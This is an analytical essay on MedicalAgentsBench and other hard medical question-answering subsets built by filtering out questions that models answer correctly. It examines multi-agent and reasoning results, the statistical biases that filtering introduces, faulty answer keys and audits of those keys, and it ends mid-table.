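The best result in the study was about 35%, from o3-mini with MDAgents, a team of simulated clinicians. On its own, o3-mini scored about 28%, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, raised that to 33%. That is about two points below MDAgents, and each of the two averages varies by about one point between runs. For the other three models, MDAgents did worse than chain-of-thought prompting.

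Asking o3-mini to reason added five points to its score, which is odd because the model reasons anyway. More than half of the gain comes from MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 15% to 40%. The team had selected these questions because models missed them when asked directly, so almost any change of prompt would probably have helped. That doesn't explain why MMLU-Pro gained so much more than the other parts, and the direct prompt may also have handled ten options badly.

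The first version of the study had a similar problem. In it, MedAgents, another method in which simulated specialists discuss a case, scored 3% on the hard MMLU-Pro questions with GPT-4o-mini, well under the 10% expected from guessing. In the revised version, it scores 31% on the same questions with the same model. The 28-point difference must come from the implementation or from how a script read the answers. Tang and colleagues had rewritten the method's code to read multiple-choice answers accurately.

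In one of the paper's printed cases, a discussion replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A five-year-old girl has a bone infection a week after a cat bit her. The correct treatment is ampicillin with sulbactam, which covers the bacterium that cats usually pass on. A single model reasoning step by step chose vancomycin to cover resistant staphylococci. In MultiPersona, the "professor" started with the correct drug but switched to vancomycin after a discussion with the "student" and the "researcher", which had both chosen it. Self-Refine, where the model revised its own answer, reached the correct drug in the second round.

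More reasoning by a single model can also lead to a wrong answer. In a question about a man with a blocked bowel and earlier abdominal surgery, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified scar tissue as the cause, but it kept reasoning, considered his diabetes and changed its answer to nerve damage. GPT-4o and o3-mini stopped at scar tissue.

MedicalAgentsBench concludes that switching to a reasoning model improves accuracy and lowers the cost per question, while adding agents to a fixed model raises both accuracy and cost. The results support the claim about reasoning models better than the claim about agents. GPT-4o with AFlow scored 30%, slightly better than o3-mini alone, but o3-mini with a better prompt, which is the comparable setup, scored 33% or more.

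Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found much the same with their own system on the 862 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, a single generalist scored 23.4% and a fixed panel of two specialists scored 18.1%. Letting the panel decide when to add specialists lowered the score to 16.9%. Models are also bad at detecting when a question needs another specialist. GPT-4.1-mini got 75% of the 894 released questions wrong and requested another specialist on three of them.

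Looking things up at the right moment did help. Accuracy rose to 26.3% when a separate model criticised the generalist's reasoning and the system then searched for the specific missing fact, compared with 23.7% when the system searched with the text of the question at the start. In one MedQA case, a patient has lost feeling along the outer forearm after heavy lifting, and the question is which movement will be weak. The early search returned accurate material about the wrong nerve, and the model kept reasoning from that nerve through to its final answer.

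### Does the subset isolate multi-step reasoning?

Tang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o falls from 88% on MedQA to 32% on the hard questions, and say that this confirms the need for deeper analysis. But the team selected these questions because models got them wrong, so a low score on them cannot show why they are hard. Six out of ten models can miss a question because it takes five steps of reasoning, because it depends on a rare fact or because its answer key is wrong, and the filter does not distinguish between these causes. Shao and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that the selection may be circular.

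MedicalAgentsBench's own results are better evidence of whether the hard questions mainly test reasoning. If they do, models trained to reason should do much better on these questions than other models. This is true for only some parts of the subset.

| Part of the hard subset | Average question length, full set (tokens) | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 257 | 6.8% | 25.1% |
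| MedBullets | 213 | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| MedQA | 167 | 32.2% | 52.9% |
| MedExQA | 19 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| MedMCQA | 19 | 25.2% | 24.1% |

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the length given for MedXpertQA covers both of its parts. On the three parts made up mostly of patient cases, o3-mini beats GPT-4o by 18 to 32 points. It has no advantage on MedExQA and MedMCQA, where questions are typically one short sentence about a fact. The most natural explanation is that models miss the short questions because they lack the fact or the question is faulty, and longer reasoning fixes neither problem.

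This comparison uses only one pair of models, which also differ in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-4o by 6 points on MedMCQA and 8 on MedExQA, which have short questions, and by 25 on MedBullets. So the claim that the subset isolates reasoning is plausible for the clinical vignettes, which make up less than half of the subset, but weak for the rest.

MedicalAgentsBench offers a standard way to compare methods of reasoning. According to ICT&Health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions*, the team stresses that it is not meant to determine which model doctors should use.

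### How later papers use it

Researchers now use the hard subsets as a standard test for new methods. In *MedCoG*, a typical example, Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a system on GPT-4o that judges how complex and how familiar a question is, then decides whether to answer directly, reason step by step, recall similar solved cases or consult a database of medical relationships. It averaged 37.5% on five of the subsets (473 questions in all), compared with 34.5% for AFlow, the best earlier method.

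A three-point difference on 473 questions is about 14 questions, which is less than the sampling margin on either score. The scores for the competing methods also came from the first version of the benchmark paper, which gave both MedAgents and MDAgents 8% on MMLU-Pro. The revised version gives them 38% and 40%. With the revised figures, MedAgents averages about 32% on the five subsets instead of 25%, and AFlow averages about 35%, so MedCoG still leads, but by a smaller margin.

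Zhao and colleagues also ran their variants on the full MedQA test as well as on its hard subset, which few papers of this kind do. Combining step-by-step reasoning with the medical database raised GPT-4o's score on the hard questions from 32% to 37%, but lowered its score on the full set from 87.8% to 87.4%. The variant answered five more questions correctly on the hard subset and five fewer overall, so it must have answered ten fewer correctly among the 1,173 questions that the filter had left out.

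## What filtering does to a score

GPT-4o scores 88% on the full MedQA test and 32% on the 100 questions that MedicalAgentsBench kept from it. Part of the drop occurs because the kept questions are harder. The rest comes from the selection itself, which would lower the score even if the kept questions were no harder than the others.

### A cap on the pool's average

MedicalAgentsBench keeps a question only if fewer than half of its ten models answer it correctly. At most four models can be right on any kept question, so the ten models cannot average more than 40% on the subset in the filtering run. If all ten improved to 95% on the full set, the filter would keep fewer questions, but the models would still average at most 40% on them.

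If a filter keeps only questions that at most m of n models answered correctly, those models can average at most m/n on the kept questions. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, generated 2,200 questions and kept those that at most two of four models answered correctly. No model was right on 147 of the kept questions, one was right on 256 and two on 610. The four models therefore averaged 36%, against a cap of 50%. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025), a benchmark of French medical exam questions, excluded from its test set any question that at least one of three small models answered correctly, so the cap for those models is zero.

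| Benchmark | Models in the filter pool | Most models that can be right on a kept question | Cap on the pool's average | Share of questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 4 | 50% | 58% of the MMLU questions |
| ARCH-B | 4 | 2 | 50% | 46% |
| MedicalAgentsBench | 10 | 4 | 40% | 8%, after sampling |
| MediQAl, single-answer questions | 3 | 0 | 0% | 26% |

The cap limits the average across models, so a single model can score above it. One model could answer every kept question correctly if the other nine averaged 33% or less, which is why o3-mini can score 52.9% on the hard MedQA questions. The pool's average is also below the cap. In the scores Shao and colleagues report, the ten models average 21% on the hard MedMCQA questions, 18% on MMLU-Pro and 12% on PubMedQA.

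### Bad luck

Suppose that every question in a set is equally hard, and that each of ten models independently has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of luck. The chance that at most four models are right on a question is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4, which is about 0.17.

The filter labels 17% of the questions as hard, although all the questions are equally difficult. The ten models average 36% on these hard questions in the filtering run, but 60% if they answer them again. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again.

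Some filtering rules let more questions into a subset by luck than others. The table gives the chance that a question survives the filter, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Chance that each model answers correctly | One model, which must be wrong | Three models, all wrong (MediQAl's rule) | Ten models, at least six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 97% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 17% |
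| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A filter that uses only one model lets through too many easy questions. If 90% of the questions in a set are easy (each model has a 90% chance of answering correctly) and 10% are hard (a 20% chance), a one-model filter keeps 17% of the set, and more than half of the questions it keeps are easy. The model scores 0% on these questions in the filtering run and 57% on a rerun. A ten-model filter keeps almost only the hard questions, and the models' average score barely changes between the filtering run and a rerun, from 19% to 20%. MediQAl's rule lets very few easy questions through, but it also removes many hard ones. Three models that guess blindly among five options will all be wrong only 51% of the time, so lucky guesses remove about half of the questions that none of the three knows.

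Real models do not make independent mistakes, because they learn from much the same text. Models from the same developer are especially alike. MedicalAgentsBench includes a question if at least six of its ten models get it wrong, and six of the ten come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A mistake shared by those six can therefore make a question "hard" even if the other four get it right.

Shared mistakes also keep the score low on a rerun. If all the models lack the same fact, they will miss the question again. If they share a weakness that depends on the wording of the prompt, the score will stay low until the wording changes.

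Models outside the pool give a rough idea of how many ordinary questions slipped in. Molavi and colleagues tested eight open models that had no part in the filtering on 840 of the hard questions. They averaged 30.0%, against 72.3% on the other questions after reweighting to the same mix of sources. If bad luck alone had produced the subset, the two figures would be about equal. Suppose instead that a share L of the subset consists of ordinary questions, on which these models score 72.3%, and that they guess on the rest, where chance is 20.4%. Then

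0.300 = 0.723L + 0.204(1 − L),

which gives an L of about 18%. Even if they got all the remaining questions wrong, L could not exceed 41%. Most of the subset therefore defeats language models in general, either because the questions are hard or because they are faulty.

### How faulty questions gather

A wrongly keyed question passes the filter if most of the pool gives the medically correct answer. Let e be the share of faulty questions in the full set, f the chance that a faulty question passes the filter and s the chance that a sound one does. The faulty share of the kept questions is

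ef / (ef + (1 − e)s).

Suppose that 3% of the original questions are faulty (e), and that the filter keeps 95% of the faulty questions (f) and 8% of the sound ones (s). The subset then contains 10.61% of the original questions, made up of 2.85% that are faulty and 7.76% that are sound, so about 27% of the subset is faulty. If all the faults were wrong answer keys, a doctor who never made a mistake would score about 73% on it.

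The share of faulty questions in the subset grows as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive the filter. When s, the fraction of sound questions that survive, is 20%, faulty questions make up 13% of the subset. They make up 42% when s is 4%, and well over half when s is 2%. A benchmark team that refiltered the same source with stronger models every year would end up with mostly faulty questions.

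Of the three assumed values, f is the least certain. Med-Gemini matched the key on about four in five of the MedQA questions that physicians judged faulty, and a question drops out of the hard subset when models reproduce its wrong key. If f were only 30%, the faulty share would be about 10%. Survival also depends on the type of fault, because a question with a missing photograph may still be answerable from the text and is therefore less likely to survive than one with a wrong key.

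Filtering with more models reduces the effect of luck but concentrates wrong answer keys in the hard subset. If 3% of the questions in the previous section's mixed set have wrong keys, and each model matches a wrong key one time in ten, a one-model filter leaves a subset with 14% wrong keys. A ten-model filter leaves one with 24%, because it removes more of the easy questions with correct keys.

Wrong answer keys can also reverse a ranking. If 27% of a subset's keys are wrong, a model that gets 40% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 29%. A model that gets only 30% of the correctly keyed questions right but matches 40% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it memorized them, scores 33%.

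### Adversarial filtering before medicine

Researchers on language understanding met these problems several years earlier, under the name of adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of common-sense puzzles, introduced a method called AFLite as a cheaper form of an existing filter that had to retrain a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out its theory and tested it widely. It works as follows:

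1. Train a language model (the adversary) on a small part of the data, and use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold, and repeat until too few exceed it or the set reaches a minimum size.

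Filtering was meant to remove examples that a program can solve from surface patterns. In SNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 72% right when it saw only the second sentence, even though the answer depends on both. After filtering, that score fell to 48.5%.

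The table shows Le Bras and colleagues' results for models that saw both sentences and were trained and tested on the same version of SNLI. The adversary in the second row was a weaker, older system.

| Version of SNLI | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 | 88.1% |
| Filtered with the older system | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 | 82.3% |
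| Filtered with BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 | 77.8% |

Filtering with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's score by 30 points and human performance by 10. The smaller training set explains little of the models' drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on an equally small random sample. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the full set had overstated what models could do, though they concede that the filter may also remove examples that are simply easy. Human performance here is agreement among the original annotators, so its drop means that the filter disproportionately kept examples on which people disagree.

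In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions, and repeated the filtering with 18 adversary models on four datasets. Two of the datasets had labels from five annotators per example. On these, the stronger the adversary, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that remained. Agreement was high on the examples removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but the formula for faulty questions predicts this pattern.

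Model rankings were also unstable after filtering. On MNLI, which is similar to SNLI but covers several genres of text, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, all scored 45% or less and within about ten points of each other, just above the 33% expected from guessing. A difference of a few questions could then move a model several places. On two sets of common-sense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, but the order changed with the adversary.

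### The penalty for having a vote

A model in the filter pool is at a disadvantage against an equally good model outside it. If nine models have voted and the filter keeps questions that at most four of them answered correctly, adding a tenth model under the same limit can remove only questions that exactly four models had answered correctly and that the tenth also gets right. The tenth model's score on the remaining questions can therefore only fall.

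With the 60% models from before, nine votes leave 26.7% of the questions, and the tenth model gets 60% of these right. Its own vote then removes some of the questions it answered correctly, which make up 10.0% of the original set. This leaves 16.6% of the set, on which it scores 36%. A model of the same ability that did not vote scores 60% on the same questions. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) gives an identity that determines the sign of this penalty, and measures its size on randomly drawn pools under the rules of released benchmarks.

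A rerun removes only the part of the penalty that comes from luck. If a model has a lasting gap in its knowledge that the other models don't have, its vote helps keep the questions that expose the gap, and it will fail them every time. Phang and colleagues found a lasting effect even though they trained the models they tested separately from the copies that did the filtering. Almost every model dropped in the ranking, often by several places, when the filtering model came from the same base model, and none rose. In another dataset, people wrote examples to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at chance on them, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

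MediQAl shows a similar pattern in medicine, as its test set is hard mainly for models like those used to select its questions. The three models used for selection were versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Bazoge then tested small models derived from these families, and four of them scored between 8% and 13% on the single-answer questions, where guessing gives 20%. Two of the four scored lower partly because they often ran out of space before they finished reasoning, but the other two, which answer without long reasoning, also scored below chance. OpenAI's o3 scored 73%.

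A filter based on one model can also fail on better models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal multiple-choice questions, showing them only the options, and filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items.

### Testing the penalty on step-by-step answers

MedicalAgentsBench offers an indirect test of the penalty. The votes appear to have come from direct answers, since the full-set scores that Shao and colleagues give as the basis for filtering are for direct answers. If so, a model that voted should face only part of the penalty when it reasons step by step. The table compares direct and step-by-step answers on the hard questions.

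| Part of the hard subset | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, step by step | o3-mini, direct | o3-mini, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 21.8% | 24.7% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| MedMCQA | 17.1% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| PubMedQA | 10.2% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 11.2% | 35.7% | 15.0% | 40.3% |
| Average of all nine parts | 11% | 20% | 28% | 33% |

GPT-4o-mini's 24.5-point gain from step-by-step prompting on MMLU-Pro does not by itself show that filtering penalizes direct answers. The same ten models voted on every source, so a penalty should appear in all of them, but the gain on MedQA is only 2.9 points. The average gain can also be explained without a penalty. For Molavi and colleagues' six open models, none of which were in the pool, reasoning added an average of 8.1 points on the hard English questions and 4.3 on the rest. The 8.1 points are close to GPT-4o-mini's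 average gain from step-by-step prompting. Some of the difference between 8.1 and 4.3 may still come from selection, because models outside the pool that answer directly probably make many of the same mistakes as the pool.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the MMLU-Pro gap. GPT-4o-mini's direct score varied by only 2.4 points over three runs. If one run had supplied the votes used for filtering and luck had produced the 11% score, the other two runs should have scored much higher.

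The answer format is a more likely explanation. Telling o3-mini to reason improves its score only a little on most sources, but by 25 points on MMLU-Pro, the only one of the four sets with up to ten options. If the direct prompt or the script that read the answers handled the longer list badly, all ten models would have failed on the same questions, and the filter would have selected those questions.

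The size of the gap is also less surprising when counted in answers. A gain of 24.5 points on 100 questions is about 25 answers, which would be 3 points on the whole health part of MMLU-Pro. Reasoning added 4.6 points there for the six models in Molavi and colleagues' study. An ordinary gain on the full set can look enormous on a subset that contains most of the questions where models could improve.

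Shao and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt only on the hard subset. Running it on the other 718 health questions would help separate these explanations. If step-by-step answers did worse there than direct ones, much of the gain on the hard questions would be regression to the mean. If they did better there too, the prompt or the reasoning does help.

### What 100 questions can show

Shao and colleagues report each score with its standard deviation over three runs. GPT-4o's 32.2% on hard MedQA has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, but its 95% sampling interval is about 9 points either way.

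The spread over reruns measures only how much a model's answers to the same 100 questions vary. A model that gave identical answers every time would have a spread of zero, but its score would still depend on which questions the team drew.

The reported spreads are puzzling on the full sets too. DeepSeek-R1's 82.2% on MedMCQA has a spread of 2.4 points over 2,816 questions, but independent random variation in single answers could produce at most 0.7 points. Something must have shifted whole runs, perhaps a setting or the hosting service, so the spreads are not a good measure of random variation either.

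### The case for filtering

Shao and colleagues defend filtering because scores on full sets crowd near the top, which hides differences between models, and because methods with many agents are too expensive to run on every question.

The cost argument for using a subset has weakened. The team spent $226 on all its experiments. The source sets hold about twelve times as many questions as the subset, so running the same experiments on every question would have cost at most about $2,700. That is a significant but affordable expense for a small group, though expensive models and longer agent discussions would raise it.

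Filtering widens some gaps between models. RoBERTa's lead over BERT grew from 1.3 points to between 4.2 and 9.6, which makes the difference easier to see. But the size of the lead depends on which model was used for filtering, and it was largest when that model was BERT, the weaker of the two.

Filtering also discards evidence. o3-mini leads GPT-4o by about 61 questions on the full MedQA test and 21 on the hard subset, so about two thirds of its net advantage lies in questions that the team filtered out or did not sample. Dropping questions that every model gets right is harmless because they can't separate models, but the ten-model rule also drops useful questions that five to nine models answer correctly.

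Filtering can hide a difference in performance. Molavi and colleagues asked the same questions in English and Swedish. On average, 14 configurations of open models scored 4.8 points lower in Swedish on the ordinary questions but only 1.3 points lower on the hard ones. Scores on the hard questions were so close to chance that they could not drop much further.

### Building a fairer subset

The simplest protection is to filter questions with one group of models and compare a different group on them. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the models that filtered it, and recommend testing many different models. The filtering models should not be closely related to the models being tested, or much weaker than them, since questions that are hard for small models soon become easy for stronger ones.

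Where the two groups must overlap, a team can use the existing votes to recompute the subset for each model, leaving out that model's vote or the votes of its whole developer family. This removes the direct penalty. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used another check. Its filter kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which could favour those families in the safety scores. The paper compared 15 models from the five families with three models from other families on 2,345 questions, adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty.

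Scores should come from new runs that were not used for filtering. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a rerun adds no information, so the team should change the order of the options or the wording of the prompt.

Data on how people did on a question can measure its difficulty without depending on models, and Shao and colleagues suggest looking for measures of this kind. MedXpertQA used examinees' answers for this. Such data do not remove faulty questions, since examinees also miss a question with a wrong answer key, but they can help find them. If strong examinees miss a question more often than weak ones, someone should check the key.

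Faulty questions accumulate whichever models are used for filtering. Phang and colleagues expect that combining several different adversary models would reduce the unfairness to any one model, but not the excess of disputed examples. Doctors therefore have to read the kept questions, and the ones that every model misses are a good place to start. The *ARCH-B* researchers treated such questions as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and reviewed all 1,013 surviving questions by hand.

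Finally, a team should publish scores on the full set, the hard subset and the questions left out. Molavi and colleagues did this for their small medical model. Training raised its English score from 17.4% to 18.7% on the hard questions and from 39.1% to 53.5% on the others. Anyone who saw only the hard-subset scores would have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing.

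## What the hard questions contain

A hard subset can contain questions that take several steps of reasoning, questions that depend on a rare fact, and faulty questions, and a low score could come from any of them. Nobody has classified every question in a hard subset by why models miss it, but several groups have examined missed questions, and their results narrow the possible explanations.

### Hard questions look like the others

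If the hard subset tested deeper reasoning, its questions might be longer, describe patients more often and contain more laboratory results. Molavi and colleagues checked this by comparing 840 hard questions from MedicalAgentsBench with the 8,893 other questions in the same collection. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each question and its options without the answer key, then labelled what the question asked for (such as a diagnosis or the next step in treatment) and whether it described a patient or gave laboratory values. A simple program also counted words and searched for typical phrases. The two methods agreed on whether there was a patient case in 93.6% of questions.

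At first the hard questions seem much longer, with a median of 61 words against 27. But this is an effect of the quotas. MedMCQA, with its one-line questions, supplies 27% of the whole collection and only 11% of the hard subset. To remove the effect, the other questions can be weighted by source:

w = h / r

where h is a source's share of the hard questions and r its share of the others. A MedMCQA question outside the subset then counts as about 0.4 of a question, and a PubMedQA question as about 2.6.

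| Feature | Hard questions | Other questions | Other questions, weighted to the same mix of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 61 | 27 | 65 |
| Describe a patient | 39.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Give laboratory values | 26.2% | 20.6% | 25.3% |
| Need a calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Concern epidemiology or research methods | 12.5% | 6.3% | 11.6% |

Hard questions differ little from the others when both groups have the same mix of sources. Slightly fewer of the hard questions ask for a diagnosis (8.7%, against 11.8% of the others), which is the opposite of what one would expect from a test of clinical reasoning.

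This result rules out longer or more detailed cases as the reason the subset is hard. Its questions may still require more reasoning steps, depend on more obscure facts or have wrong answer keys; the labels don't cover any of these possibilities.

Accuracy by question type gives weak evidence about what makes questions hard. Over the whole collection, the open models did best on calculations (73.8%) and basic science (72.9%) and worst on the next step in a patient's care (54.9%) and on ethics and communication (55.6%). Models handle calculations well even though these often take several steps. Questions about the next step often have two reasonable options, and the right choice can depend on which guideline the examiner followed. However, the mix of sources differs by question type, so part of the gap may only reflect how hard each exam is.

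### What models can still solve

Molavi and colleagues tested eight open models, six of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. On the hard questions in English, the configurations averaged 28.1%, where chance is 20.4%. That is 0.10 on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The best, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, scored 44.0%, or 0.30 on the same scale. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning scored 17.3%, which is below chance.

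The 840 questions fall into three groups:

- A majority of the configurations solved 103 questions (12%) in both English and Swedish.
- At most two of the fourteen solved 323 questions (38%) in either language.
- The remaining 414 (49%) lie in between.

For comparison, only 10% of the other questions, weighted to the same mix, were answered incorrectly by all but two configurations in both languages. The filter did find unusually difficult or faulty questions, but it left out 977 that the configurations failed just as consistently, largely because MedicalAgentsBench took only 200 questions from MedXpertQA.

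Turning on reasoning raised the six models' scores on the hard questions by about eight points. Supplying missing facts helped less. In experiments by Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, searching for the specific missing fact raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about three points. Therefore, neither method, at least in the forms tried so far, helps models answer most of the hard questions. Stronger models may answer more of them correctly, but some questions may have no correct answer.

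### Why students counted more steps

The medical students who counted reasoning steps for Shao and colleagues seem to have reached a different conclusion. Half of the questions they rated came from the full sets and half from the hard subsets. They rated most of the ordinary MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions as needing one or two steps, and most of the hard ones at the top of the five-level scale. They rated equal numbers of questions from every source, so the quotas do not explain the difference.

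Both findings can be true because a question's length doesn't determine how much reasoning it requires. The made-up question "Which vitamin can run low during standard treatment for tuberculosis?" has ten words and describes no patient, but the reader has to recall that the treatment includes isoniazid and that isoniazid depletes vitamin B6. A 120-word vignette can be answered from a single telltale finding. Two sets of questions can therefore match in length and format but differ in the number of reasoning steps.

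A second explanation, less favourable to the subset, is that some of the extra steps may come from faults in the questions. Justifying a wrong answer key or working around a missing graph takes a long chain of inference, and the students gave a high step count to one question whose graph was missing. The published protocol describes training and a joint practice session, but no attempt to hide which questions came from the hard subset. A student who knows that a question defeated most models may look harder for hidden steps.

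The ratings also cover only 90 hard questions, ten per source. They are reasonable evidence that hard questions take more steps on average, but much weaker evidence that models fail because of those steps, since nobody compared the step counts with the models' errors.

### The 107 questions that every model missed

Questions that every model solves or misses can also help show what makes questions hard. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many of their twelve main models solved each of 3,076 questions. All twelve solved 1,448, and none solved 107. The last column of the table shows how many of those 107 each set would contribute if the misses were proportional to set size.

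| Set | Questions | Missed by all twelve | Expected from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 | 44 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 48 | 35 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 42 | 17 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 5 | 11 |

PubMedQA contributes two and a half times its proportional share of the questions that all twelve models miss. MedBullets contributes less than half of its share, even though it has the lowest proportion of questions that all twelve models solve (33%). If the questions every model misses were simply the most demanding clinical cases, MedBullets should have supplied more of them.

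On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models also chose the same wrong option. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, this would have happened on roughly 20 of the questions (about 6% of those with three wrong options and 39% of those from PubMedQA, which has two). The models were therefore not guessing, and either had learned correct information that contradicts the answer key or shared a mistake.

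In one published MedMCQA example, the answer key, or at least the question's wording, appears to be at fault. The question asks which statement about the lower second primary (baby) molar is true. One option begins "All buccal cusp are fo same size>" and continues with a similar phrase about the lingual (tongue-side) cusps. Dental textbooks describe three buccal (cheek-side) cusps of nearly equal size and two lingual cusps that also match each other in size. If the stray ">" stands for "and", the option is true. If it means "larger than", the option makes a different claim about the two groups. Ten models chose A and the key is B, but even a test-taker who knows the tooth's anatomy has to guess what the option means.

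In another example, the models may well be wrong. A 43-year-old man has had bright red blood in his stool since the morning, after drinking too much and vomiting all night. All twelve models chose B, but the key is C. Nananukul and Kejriwal print only the answer letters because they cannot republish the MedBullets text. The vomiting suggests a tear at the lower end of the gullet, which is probably what the models chose. But blood from so high up usually turns black before it leaves the body, and bright red blood more often comes from the lower bowel. If C names a source there, the key is correct and the question is a good test of whether the reader notices that the most conspicuous clue does not fit the bleeding.

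Among the remaining published cases, one question refers to a figure that the dataset lacks. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. In PubMedQA, many cases depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe".

But garbled text doesn't always make a question hard. One MedMCQA question that Warner and colleagues had a physician review asks for the "screening area" for trachoma, an eye infection, and offers age ranges as answers. Someone who knows that trachoma surveys examine children aged one to nine can still answer it. A filter that removes easy questions is likely to drop such a question, so the faults that remain in a hard subset are mainly those that mislead knowledgeable readers.

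### Auditing the keys with another model

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys of 612 questions: the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model solved, as a control. The auditor saw the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

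| Group | Questions | Objections that stood | Wrong key | Outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor objected to 61% of the questions that every model missed, but called only 18% wrong or outdated. The other questions that drew objections may have acceptable keys but still be unfair, because a doctor could justify a different option. These questions lower the highest attainable score on a hard subset less than wrong keys do, because a perfect test-taker would still get some of them right.

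No clinician checked these verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 was trained on much of the same text as the twelve models and can share their misconceptions. On 45 of the 94 questions where the models converged on one wrong option, the second reviewer chose that option too. This agreement could result from a wrong answer key or from a mistake that all the models learned from the same websites. In the question about the man with bright red blood, for example, a model misled by the vomiting clue would mark a correct key as wrong.

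The control group shows only that the auditor doesn't object at random. Every model answers those 60 questions in line with the key, so another strong model would probably accept the keys too. A more demanding control would use hard questions whose keys doctors have confirmed, and count how many the auditor rejects.

Some outside evidence suggests that model audits find real errors. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), a model reviewed each label in MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, five times and marked it as suspicious if at least four reviews objected. A physician on the research team looked at seven suspicious labels and agreed with the objection every time. Seven cases are very few, though. If physicians agreed with only two thirds of such objections, they would still agree with all seven about 6% of the time. The physician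 also read the model's criticism before deciding, and calculation errors are easier to verify than a disputed choice between two treatments.

Removing all 125 questions with a standing objection raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but left the order of the twelve models unchanged, except for breaking a tie between the two DeepSeek models. Part of the reason is that 65 of the 125 were missed by all twelve models, so removing them could not change the order. Only the other 60, about 2% of all the questions, could do so. In a hard subset of 100 questions, faulty items make up a larger share and could reorder models that are only a few answers apart.

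### Clinicians on questions that GPT-4 missed

Doctors have worked through a comparable set of questions, in a study with a different purpose. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) wanted long, wrong answers with expert notes on the errors, to test whether people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones. For the medical part, they chose 319 questions from the five-option version of MedQA. GPT-4 had answered 255 of them (80%) wrongly and 64 correctly. This put GPT-4 at chance, so its choice of an option was no evidence that the option was correct.

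Questions that referred to images, and those whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search, were dropped before any clinician saw the set. This removed one kind of faulty question and many that were easy to look up.

Two clinicians worked on each question. One, a medical resident who had passed a British postgraduate exam for physicians, answered all 319. The second came from a pool of nine: seven doctors licensed in the UK, one about to be, and a surgical resident eligible to practise in the United States. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Their main task was to criticise GPT-4's full answer, which usually discussed all five options, so they saw that answer but not the answer key.

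The first clinician matched the answer key on 52.0% of the questions, and clinicians in the pool matched it on 50.7% to 58.8%. Recchia and colleagues set aside as unreliable the 97 questions on which neither clinician matched the key. They kept the other 222, of which GPT-4 had answered 160 wrongly and 62 correctly. These figures let us work out how the clinicians did on each group.

| GPT-4's answer | Questions | At least one clinician matched the key | Neither did |
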